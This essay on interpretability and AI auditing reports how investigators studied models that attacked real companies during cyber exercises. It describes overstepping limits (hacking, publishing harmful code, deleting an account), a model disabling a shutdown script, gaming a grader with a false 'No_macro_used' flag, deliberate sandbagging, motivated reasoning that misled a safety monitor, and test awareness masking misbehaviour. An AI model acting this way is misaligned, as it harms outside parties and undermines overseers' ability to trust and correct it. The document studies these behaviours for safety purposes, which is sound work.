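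Some evidence also suggests that probes detect more than wording. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one family of models detected deception in two others, and that it also worked with new ways of prompting a lie and in other languages. A probe that had learned only which English phrases sound false should have failed in other languages. But all of these models might react similarly to an instruction to deceive, so the result doesn't show that the probe would detect a lie that a model wasn't instructed to tell.

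Cooney and colleagues reply that a detector may be useful even if it tracks something that only tends to accompany lying, because an auditor can combine it with other evidence. They think this modest use is plausible, but that current detectors are far from supporting a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal to escape".

Even a perfect measure of belief would miss some bad motives. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two models that behaved with equal hostility. The probes detected the deceptive model 96% of the time but mostly missed the sincerely hostile one, because it was open about its hostility and there was no lie to detect.

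### When Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test

A model has evaluation awareness when it represents internally that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. This matters because developers learn about a model largely by putting it in made-up situations. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model finds out that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and in one transcript its reasoning never mentioned a test. But a natural language autoencoder's description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

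During their audit of the model before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this was. They picked 50 tokens at random from each response, generated a description of the activation at each token, and had another model check whether any of the descriptions referred to a test. If at least one did, they counted the response as showing awareness of a test.

They also tried the method on 50 ordinary coding sessions from inside Anthropic. It flagged two (4%), both of which were about designing evaluations, and the researchers treated this as a rough background rate. The rate from internal readings exceeded 5% in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, none of the model's responses mentioned suspecting a test. Only in the blackmail evaluation did more than 5% of responses mention it.

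These percentages are easy to misread, because the method would mark about 5% of responses even if only one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake. The article *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the readings showed awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, compared with under 1% of real conversations. But some of the descriptions named the benchmark, so the model may simply have recognised a famous test.

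The readings can also be too low. In the blackmail evaluation, the model stated its suspicion more often than the descriptions showed it, partly because the 50 tokens came from responses thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion didn't mention it. The researchers recommend using the readings only to compare one evaluation with another, because a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test.

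Nobody can check the readings against what the model really believed, so the researchers tested whether the readings changed when they altered things that ought to affect its suspicion. They took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and on a similar prompt that didn't, and used this as a steering direction. Adding the direction raised the readings on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered them. On three safety evaluations from the original audit, subtracting it more strongly steadily reduced both the internal readings and the model's written remarks about being tested.

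The fall in written remarks is useful evidence that the steering affected more than the measuring tool. The change in the tool's readings is weaker evidence by itself, because the researchers had altered activations, which are what the tool reads.

They also had Claude rewrite the prompts from 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, it turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The readings fell or stayed the same in every case, but several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

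A developer could instead ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the question might prompt the model to notice clues it had missed the first time, and that a deceptive model might not answer honestly. They plan to use the internal readings in future pre-release audits. The readings are less suitable for monitoring a model in everyday use, because the autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, whereas a linear probe needs only a simple sum.

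### Why good behaviour in a test proves less

A model that has bad motives and suspects a test has a good reason to behave well for now, like the waiting spy. The suspicion itself isn't a sign of bad motives.

Suppose a principal thinks there is a 50% chance that her model has the aims she wants. A model with those aims will behave well in 99% of tests. A model with other aims will behave well half the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and 95% of the time when it does. Seeing good behaviour in a test should therefore raise her confidence to about 66% if the model doesn't suspect it is being tested, but only to 51% if it does.

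Suspecting a test appears to change how models behave. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research with reasoning models. When the researchers removed signs of test awareness from a model's written reasoning, it took covert actions more often, and when they added such signs, it took them less often. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in Opus 4.6 and earlier models. Some of the good behaviour developers see in tests may therefore depend on the model recognising that it is being tested.

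Developers can use steering to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested and see whether it still behaves well, which is more useful than only measuring its suspicion. If it does behave well, that is stronger evidence about its motives than the same conduct in an ordinary test. If it behaves worse, they still have to find out whether the steering removed its suspicion or damaged its judgment.

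A model may also try to influence whoever is grading it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on testing that model. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are small programs that automate a series of steps. It used one anyway, then added a variable called "No_macro_used" and set it to true. Its visible reasoning didn't mention a grader, but the descriptions of its activations did, and they included the phrase "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

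Here the program itself supports the descriptions, since the false label had no obvious use except to mislead a checker. That makes them more believable than descriptions with no other support. But an auditor who read the program carefully might have reached the same conclusion without looking inside the model.

Suspicion can also make bad behaviour harder to interpret. If a model blackmails Kyle while its activations suggest that it thinks he is fictional, it might be willing to blackmail real people too, or it might be playing along with a story. To find out, a developer would have to make the situation more convincing and run it again.

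## What did investigators learn about why AI agents attacked real systems in 2026?

In 2026, AI models attacked real companies and people during cybersecurity tests, often while writing that their targets were simulated. To judge the models' motives, investigators had to determine whether the attacks were honest mistakes. Unlike the people who investigated Ana Montes, they could rerun the models from any point in the case and see what they did next.

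On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three such incidents, and in August it found a fourth. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve a secret piece of text from a fictional target's computers. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its targets |
|---|---|---|
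| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | They were simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into an outside system after its own target shut down | They belonged to a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data from a company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's, and deleted a user's account | They were real, but part of the exercise |
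| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over an outside machine after accidentally breaking its own target | They were part of the exercise |

The models' usual safeguards against hacking were off, as is standard in these tests, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But its pre-release checks had not led it to expect anything this serious. In June, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests.

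### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, saying the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. If so, the models did not knowingly choose to attack real systems, and the incidents reveal little about their aims.

The evidence for this explanation was the models' chain of thought, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that people need to think harder about what a model believes when it reasons towards the conclusion that suits it, which is called motivated reasoning.

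Anthropic reached much the same view in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, published in September. It withdrew the July explanation and said it should have avoided such strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". It attributed the mistake to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. The first search for incidents, also hasty, covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth case. A second search covered roughly 481 million and found no others as severe.

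The September assessment attributed the attacks to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Anthropic defines biased reasoning as interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify the model's actions, and recklessness as continuing a task even when this could cause harm. The assessment found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight.

So an ordinary aim, finishing the job, best explains the attacks. One fault was that the models let this aim override the evidence, and the other was that they let it override other people's interests. A principal should care about both, because she will give her delegate other jobs, some of which will turn out to be impossible.

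### What the models wrote

Reading the chain of thought is the simplest way to investigate a model's reasons, though Anthropic warns that models don't always write down everything they are thinking. Mythos 5 wrote a lot in its chain of thought. It usually treated signs that it had reached the real internet as proof of a very elaborate simulation. Early on, it wrote that one website's defences seemed like those of the real internet and that attacking the real site would not be okay. One step later, it wrote that it was fairly confident the site was simulated.

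To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that the system was real, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of the original run's actions, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. It described the results as part of the simulation 72% of the time and did not address whether they were real the other 27%.

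Two differences between the conditions probably exaggerate this gap. The copies had to answer the question, whereas the original model could ignore it. The original model had also been told there was no internet access, which is a fair reason to doubt the first few signs of access. But neither difference explains why it hardly changed its mind over more than 1,800 actions.

The internal research model did better, spending a long time testing whether the internet was real before wrongly concluding that it was simulated. During that testing, it labelled 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% for a separate copy. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model decided it was in a simulation 75% of the time.

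Mythos 5's reasoning also misled an AI monitor that Anthropic uses to review transcripts for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the internal research model's case, though, the monitor noticed the harm only because the model had written about it, so it would not be safe to ignore everything a model writes about its actions.

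### Interrupting the attack to ask about it

Investigators can cut off a transcript at any point, insert a question and see how the model answers. Anthropic did this throughout Mythos 5's run. Shortly after the model committed to publishing its package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. That figure fell to around 15% by about action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, even though evidence that the internet was real had accumulated throughout the run.

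The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that operators would not see, in 27% of answers compared with 13% ordinarily. Anthropic calls this effect small. An official might also admit more when told that a conversation is off the record.

When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the investigators asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of cases, it took back the admission and insisted everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down its plans in only 7%. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was proceeding, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%.

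Anthropic notes that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of the model's beliefs. They needn't be lies, though, since people also sincerely give inconsistent accounts of their own reasons. The answers also changed with the wording of the question, which Anthropic lists as the method's main weakness.

Some of the questions were leading. In 75% of answers, Opus 4.7 said it had permission to attack the company. Investigators then asked who had given permission, whether it covered a real company's live system, and what the model should do if it couldn't point to any. Every time, it conceded that it had none. The internal research model at least partly admitted bias in every answer when the question spelled out how its reasoning had been lopsided. A model that tends to agree with people might say the same. But agreement wasn't automatic, since Mythos 5 admitted bias only about 23%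 of the time when asked about a key decision in its own transcript.

### Changing the evidence and running it again

Resampling means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often with the evidence edited, to see whether it acts differently. Of these methods, it comes closest to testing motive directly.

Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to its plan. When signs that the systems were real were added, the share of runs in which the model wrote that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the test environment stayed at roughly 45%. If the model had attacked because it thought its targets were fake, it should have attacked less often when persuaded that they might be real.

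Telling the model plainly that the target was a live machine on the public internet had more effect. It then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. Whether people were real therefore made some difference to its behavior, but it seems to have treated any remaining doubt as permission to continue.

Reminders also lost their effect quickly. When Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the message was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since reading it. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model continues an approach mainly because it has already started it.

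The same experiments suggest a different reason for Opus 4.7's attack. Whether it had permission affected what Opus 4.7 did, but it almost never checked. The model had already written that the company was real, and adding a record of a years-old business barely changed how often it took some action against the company, which was 69% of runs without the record and 67% with it. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, nearly all of it just reading pages or data, and a firm instruction from the user reduced it to zero.

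The internal research model stopped by itself when it recognised a real company, which made it look like the best behaved of the three. But when Anthropic reran that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further batch of ten actions, it would have stopped within 400 actions about nine times out of ten. If whatever kept it going in one batch also kept it going in the next, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is right. A human official's record also shows only what she did once, and nobody can rerun her decisions to find out how close she came to acting differently.

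Another rerun gives some reason to think better of the model. Anthropic added an instruction saying that it could quit without penalty if the exercise was broken and it gave a valid reason. Starting from the point where its original target had shut down, the model quit within four turns every time. So it wasn't particularly aiming to attack anyone, and with no way to give up, it kept finding reasons to go on. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic has examined that case less closely and finds it less worrying.

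These reruns also have limits. Another Claude model often had to simulate the outside world, and its responses may have been unrealistic. Each rerun started partway through a transcript that showed the model's earlier behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to repeat that behaviour. AI systems graded most of the results, although this matters less when comparing edited runs with unedited ones.

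### What the activations added

Anthropic used two tools, natural language autoencoders and the template lens, to look for a mismatch between what the models wrote and what they represented internally. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a large collection of text. An activation that resembles the average activation before "perhaps" might indicate doubt, even if the model then writes something confident.

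In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, its text contained no hedging, but the template lens showed raised signals for words of uncertainty at 11.6% of token positions. The rate in matched control sentences was 8.2%, a difference of about one token in 30.

The natural language autoencoders produced a more suggestive result. In 234 actions, the model explicitly described the environment as simulated in its reasoning. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text indicated this. In one case, the model wrote about a simulated payment page while the description referred to a real one.

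This could be a belief that the model was not writing down. But "real" is ambiguous, and a description might use it for a payment page because the page worked or looked authentic. These tools also produce false descriptions. Anthropic gives no background rate for this test, so it is hard to tell how many of the 44 are evidence of such a belief.

The autoencoders' descriptions also contained signs of rationalisation when Mythos 5 answered follow-up questions, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Of 2,430 responses that called the model's actions harmless, 103 (4%) showed these signs on at least ten tokens in at least three of five repeated readings. Anthropic notes that the descriptions may only have summarised the text, because the model really was arguing that its situation was simulated.

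Anthropic looked at 210 answers in which the internal research model said it would not attack a real target but then continued anyway. Ten showed stable signs of rationalisation. Answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped showed none. The comparison is sensible but may have been too small. If the comparison group was the 15 remaining answers to the same question, it had about an even chance of showing no signs even if rationalisation was equally common in both groups.

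Anthropic considers the results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own, but says they "weakly" suggest that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. Of its four methods, it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That trust is awkward because Anthropic had just withdrawn an account based on written reasoning, but the September assessment at least checked the reasoning against other evidence.

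Anthropic could have reached its two main conclusions without access to Mythos 5's activations. The evidence for biased reasoning came mostly from comparing the model's judgments in and out of context, and the evidence for recklessness came from what it did in the original run and the reruns. The activations bear on whether the model partly knew that what it was writing was false. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and a lie detector would have detected nothing if the model had convinced itself.

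### The British investigation

The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test. After failing to get into the simulated network it was supposed to attack, the model tried to get harmful code into a stranger's real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also invented several people to press the project's owner to accept the change, but the attack failed.

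Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* recounts that the model at one point concluded that this was "happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and carried on. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors", according to The Record. It also urged caution in interpreting the incident because its own test design choices had played a part.

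In October the institute published a fuller inquiry, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). It relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, along with what it did in reruns. When a transcript becomes too long, a model summarises it and works from the summary. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the project's owner was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue in a simulated environment, or asked it about the owner.

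After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. With all 16 edits, it still continued in every run, counting preparation for an attack as continuing. When the researchers added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's finding that one flat statement kept Mythos 5 from its original route. The two attacks were different, and the position of the information may also explain the discrepancy. Anthropic put its statement in the latest result the model read, while the institute put its facts in a long summary of earlier work.

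Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the owner was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, a model could answer an interviewer sincerely and its answers could still be a poor guide to how it behaves on such tasks.

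The researchers also catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the owner was simulated. The one Mythos 5 used most often was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers also have such files. Sometimes it argued that nobody running a responsible exercise would point it at an uninvolved stranger, so the owner must be part of the exercise. That argument assumes the attack was part of the exercise.

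All the invalid arguments the researchers observed favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. Ordinary incompetence should produce some errors in the other direction, and Mythos 5 made more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did. The researchers therefore think its reasoning was motivated, probably by completing its task. However, they knew that the owner was real, and people tend to be less alert to bad arguments for a true conclusion, so they may have missed some errors in the other direction.

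Anthropic published a parallel analysis on the same day. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The company said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The two teams shared findings as they worked, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two separate inquiries.

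### Why did newer models behave better?

To see how widespread the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and measured how often each tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did it.

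GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same clean record, but they gave different reasons for holding back. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would run into practical obstacles. Provided these written reasons are the true ones, a principal would expect GPT-5.5 to become more dangerous if the obstacles went away.

Newer Anthropic models clearly did better than Mythos 5. Anthropic partly credits training on impossible tasks, which rewards the model only for accepting failure. It had left an early version of this training out of the final Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that it made the model lazy, and now calls that decision a mistake.

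It later tested the idea by giving more training of this kind to a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the midway copy averaged about 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the copy with the extra training about 2.8.

Järviniemi and colleagues are less confident that the newer models' motives have improved. Mythos 5 suspected in only 2% of runs that the exercise was testing its alignment, meaning whether it would behave as its developers intend. The newer Anthropic models suspected this much more often, and models that suspect it generally don't attack. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

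Anthropic's experiment shows more directly that training can change the behaviour, but it doesn't settle this disagreement. The scores came from simulated tests, and the extra training might have taught the model both to accept failure and to recognise such tests. Using steering to suppress the newer models' suspicion that they are being tested could help settle the disagreement.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5, and the two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. A model may therefore behave worse if it thinks nothing is real and better if it thinks its character is being checked, and both thoughts are more likely in a test than at work. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad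 behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said this when real people were involved.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation with Redwood Research in August that, according to its title, examined the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration".

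Mythos 5 usually explained away the possibility that it was doing wrong. By contrast, the OpenAI agent whose reasoning VandeHei and Allen quoted admitted that its exploit was out of scope but argued for continuing. A reader of the transcript can recognise the second kind of excuse more easily.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests that an interest in scores can lead to such attacks. Anthropic put its models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. None of the eight production models it tested attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in scoring attacked in 38% of runs. The researchers knew something about this model's motives because they had shaped them, but a simplified simulation can't show that the OpenAI agents acted for the same reason.

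METR is also investigating Anthropic's incidents. Its agreement, which initially lasts eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the attacks and allows employees to share confidential information. The institute is giving METR its transcripts too. METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is separate from this work, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

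## How far is "inspectable in principle" from inspectable in practice?

The people at Anthropic who investigated Mythos 5's attacks had its weights, its transcripts and the company's newest tools, and they could still have reached their main conclusions without reading its activations. Access to a model is only the start of an inspection. Before a principal can rely on what a tool shows about her delegate's motives:

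- someone must have saved the activations, or be able to produce them again;
- a tool must translate them into something people understand;
- the translation must be correct;
- it must cover enough of the model's computation to rule a motive out;
- the method must work on agents that run for many hours;
- it must be fast enough to use while the agent is working.

An investigator looking back at one incident can work slowly and may need to explain only a few actions. A principal about to hand over years of decisions needs everything on the list. She also needs the readings to stay reliable when training pressure acts on what they measure, and nobody can yet promise that they will.

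### Saving the activations

This requirement is the closest to being met. In Yascha Mounk's interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, says that neuroscientists can take five years to look at a handful of neurons, while his field can look at billions of signals in a few minutes.

Storing all of those signals would take a lot of space. Llama 3.3 70B, the open model used in AuditBench, has 80 layers, and each produces 8,192 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, that is about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 terabytes for an agent that reads and writes a million tokens.

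But developers seldom need to store them, because the same weights and the same text produce almost exactly the same activations again. They only have to keep the full transcript, including any reasoning that users don't see, and the exact version of the model that wrote it. If a company updated a model of this size every week, a year's 52 versions would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Nobody can reproduce a person's past thoughts this way, such as what went on in Ana Montes's head on the day she agreed to work for Cuba.

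### Translating them correctly

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by researchers from many of the field's main companies and universities, divides reverse-engineering a network into three steps. Researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. The review finds unsolved problems in all three steps.

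The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) tells the history of the first two steps. Researchers began by looking for single neurons that stood for single concepts, and mostly didn't find them. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", for example, and neurons 1 and 3 might mean "chair". Sparse autoencoders search for combinations like these. By 2025, though, teams mapping the same model had got different results, and components with clear labels had turned out to be vague. One labelled "God" might become active on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no obvious connection to religion.

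Vague labels could be disastrous when they describe motives, though they are only a nuisance when they describe religion. For example, a component labelled "deceiving the user" might also respond to magic tricks and surprise parties.

The tools are improving. In October 2026, three months after Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a better version in *Circuits Updates*. The original gives equal weight to all the text positions it averages over, although some are very noisy. The new version sorts activations into clusters, makes a separate calculation for each, and learns how much weight to give each, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad clusters. It also filters spurious words out of the readings. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than the original did. They ask readers to treat the work like a colleague's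 remarks at a lab meeting, so some of it may not hold up.

This is welcome progress, but it also means that some of the words in earlier readings were noise. When the readings concern a model's aims, researchers have no known correct answers to check them against, so they can't tell which words are noise.

### Why a clean result proves so little

One good reading of a model's internals can be enough to expose a bad motive. If the reading suggests that an agent is trying to please a grader, investigators can test this by steering the agent, even if they understand very little else about the model.

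Certifying that a model's motives are good would require showing that it has no other aims, including aims that no recorded run has triggered. Suppose a principal thinks there is a 50% chance that her model has a bad motive. Her tool can't detect 30% of the bad motives a model might have, perhaps because it has no labels for them. It has a 20% chance of detecting any of the others each time that motive becomes active, and it never raises a false alarm.

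If the tool finds nothing on ten occasions when a bad motive would have been active, she should lower her estimate from 50% to about 27%. After ten thousand such occasions, her estimate would be 23%, and further readings would hardly change it, because the remaining risk comes from motives that the tool can't detect. To get below 1%, she would need a tool that can detect at least about 99% of bad motives, and some reason to believe that it can.

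Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes the same point in a personal essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He asks whether someone would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before declaring it free of deception. He is more hopeful that interpretability could demonstrate a problem, but thinks that failing to find one "tells us little".

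Current coverage falls well short of all those figures. Sparse autoencoders leave part of every activation unexplained, and Nanda's team sees no sign that this error is going away. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who helped start the field, has said that much of what is in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

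In theory, an inspector could also certify a network's motives by understanding its mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues define such understanding as knowing the mechanisms well enough to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. An inspector who could make such predictions wouldn't need to search for hidden aims one by one, because any aim that mattered would show up in her predictions. Nobody can do this yet for a large language model, so inspectors are in much the same position as clearance adjudicators, who have indicators of disloyalty but no positive test for allegiance.

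### Agents that run for hours

An agent that works overnight might read and write a million tokens. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing one layer's activations across the whole run would take 500 million tokens. At an ordinary pace, a person would need more than 12 working years to read them.

Inspectors could have another AI system read the descriptions, or they could read a sample. Sampling works for thoughts that last but is likely to miss brief ones. If the agent considered deceiving someone for only 20 tokens out of the million, an inspector who picked 50 tokens at random would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on any of them.

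Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in an earlier edition of *Circuits Updates*, describe an experimental sparse autoencoder that works with averages over each whole conversation turn. That should make long transcripts more manageable, but averaging makes brief activity harder to see. A component active at strength 10 for only five tokens of a 1,000-token turn would average 0.05.

There are difficulties besides length. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, write that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models, complicated environments, agents and long chains of thought. Part of the reason is that an agent's computation extends outside the network. The model picks each word partly at random and reads it back, or it runs a program and receives a result that nobody could have predicted from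 its activations. Circuit tracing may explain why the model wrote one word, but explaining why it attacked a company on its thousandth action would require combining a great many such explanations with everything the model received from outside.

### Reading a model while it works

Probes need so little compute that they can run on everything a model does, and Nanda's essay recommends them as a first layer of monitoring. When a probe flags an action, the system would run a slower, more accurate check, such as having another model read the agent's reasoning. If a probe flagged 1% of an agent's actions, the slower check would use a hundredth of the compute needed to check them all. But the slower check would never run on actions the probe missed, and a probe only checks for what it was trained to find.

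Live monitoring is already practical for problems that people suspect in advance. Methods that might reveal something nobody had thought of are still mostly used after the model has acted. One example of such a surprise is that Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to represent the person behind its English prompts as a Russian speaker.

Someone also has to know what to do about an alarm. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) complains that current methods "rarely connect understanding to action". He proposes a system that would let a doctor or lawyer with no knowledge of neural networks question a model, get an explanation in the terms of her own profession, and order a specific correction, with a forecast of its side effects. The paper is a research agenda, and nobody has built the whole system.

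### Less of the reasoning is in writing

Investigators have relied heavily on what models write before they act. This evidence has always been imperfect, but they had good reason to expect it to contain something useful. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of work before it has to write something down. On a hard enough problem it needs its chain of thought, as most people need paper for long multiplication, and investigators can read whatever it writes there.

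That reason is becoming weaker. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found it harder to catch problems by reading GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought than by reading that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Neither finding shows that the models are hiding anything, since a model can leave reasoning unwritten without trying to conceal it. But a model that can work out a simple plan without writing it down could keep that plan out of the transcript, whatever its motives.

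Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research had earlier found that some models' written reasoning was full of words such as "marinade", "overshadow" and "watchers", used in ways that were hard to interpret, according to The Decoder. In one example, a model listed all ten correct answers to a test in its reasoning, then submitted only five answers, two of which it had deliberately changed to wrong ones. Anyone who read the reasoning could see that the model knew the correct answers, but if it had worked them out without writing them down, its submission would have looked like ordinary ignorance.

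This decline is a good reason to improve tools that read activations directly, as Lindsey argues, but it also makes those tools harder to check. Researchers have mostly tested them against text, for example by training a model to lie and keeping only the lies it revealed in its written reasoning. As models write down less of their reasoning, there will be fewer such cases to test a lie detector on.

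Developers have some control over how inspectable their models are. Anthropic now assesses the effect of significant algorithm changes on monitorability before using them in training, according to Mathur (2026), in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A rival that skipped this step might get a more capable model sooner, so it is unclear how long the practice would last without rules that bind all developers.

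### Why Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed their aims

For years the most ambitious researchers in interpretability aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, which would have met the requirements for both translation and coverage. Two of the leading teams have since moved away from that goal.

Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction on 1 December 2025, in a post by Nanda, Engels and colleagues. They were disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including their own, and near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. They also thought very powerful AI might arrive within two to five years, and wanted research that would be useful in time.

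Part of their disappointment came from sparse autoencoders, which they had spent much of 2024 studying. They had judged their progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but eventually realised that they didn't know how much a smaller error mattered. They learned more by using the autoencoders for specific tasks. For example, they had expected probes built from an autoencoder's components to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but these probes generally didn't. They still consider autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

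The team now picks a practical problem first and tries the simplest method on it. Its favourite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no bad behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests because it had become so good at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a steering direction associated with that recognition, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. They didn't need to understand much about the model to discover that its original test results were misleading.

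Sometimes the simplest way to explain a model's behaviour doesn't involve its internals. DeepMind researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through a list of maths problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers told it that shutting down took priority over the maths, it always complied. They reasonably ended the investigation there, but their method depended on a readable chain of thought.

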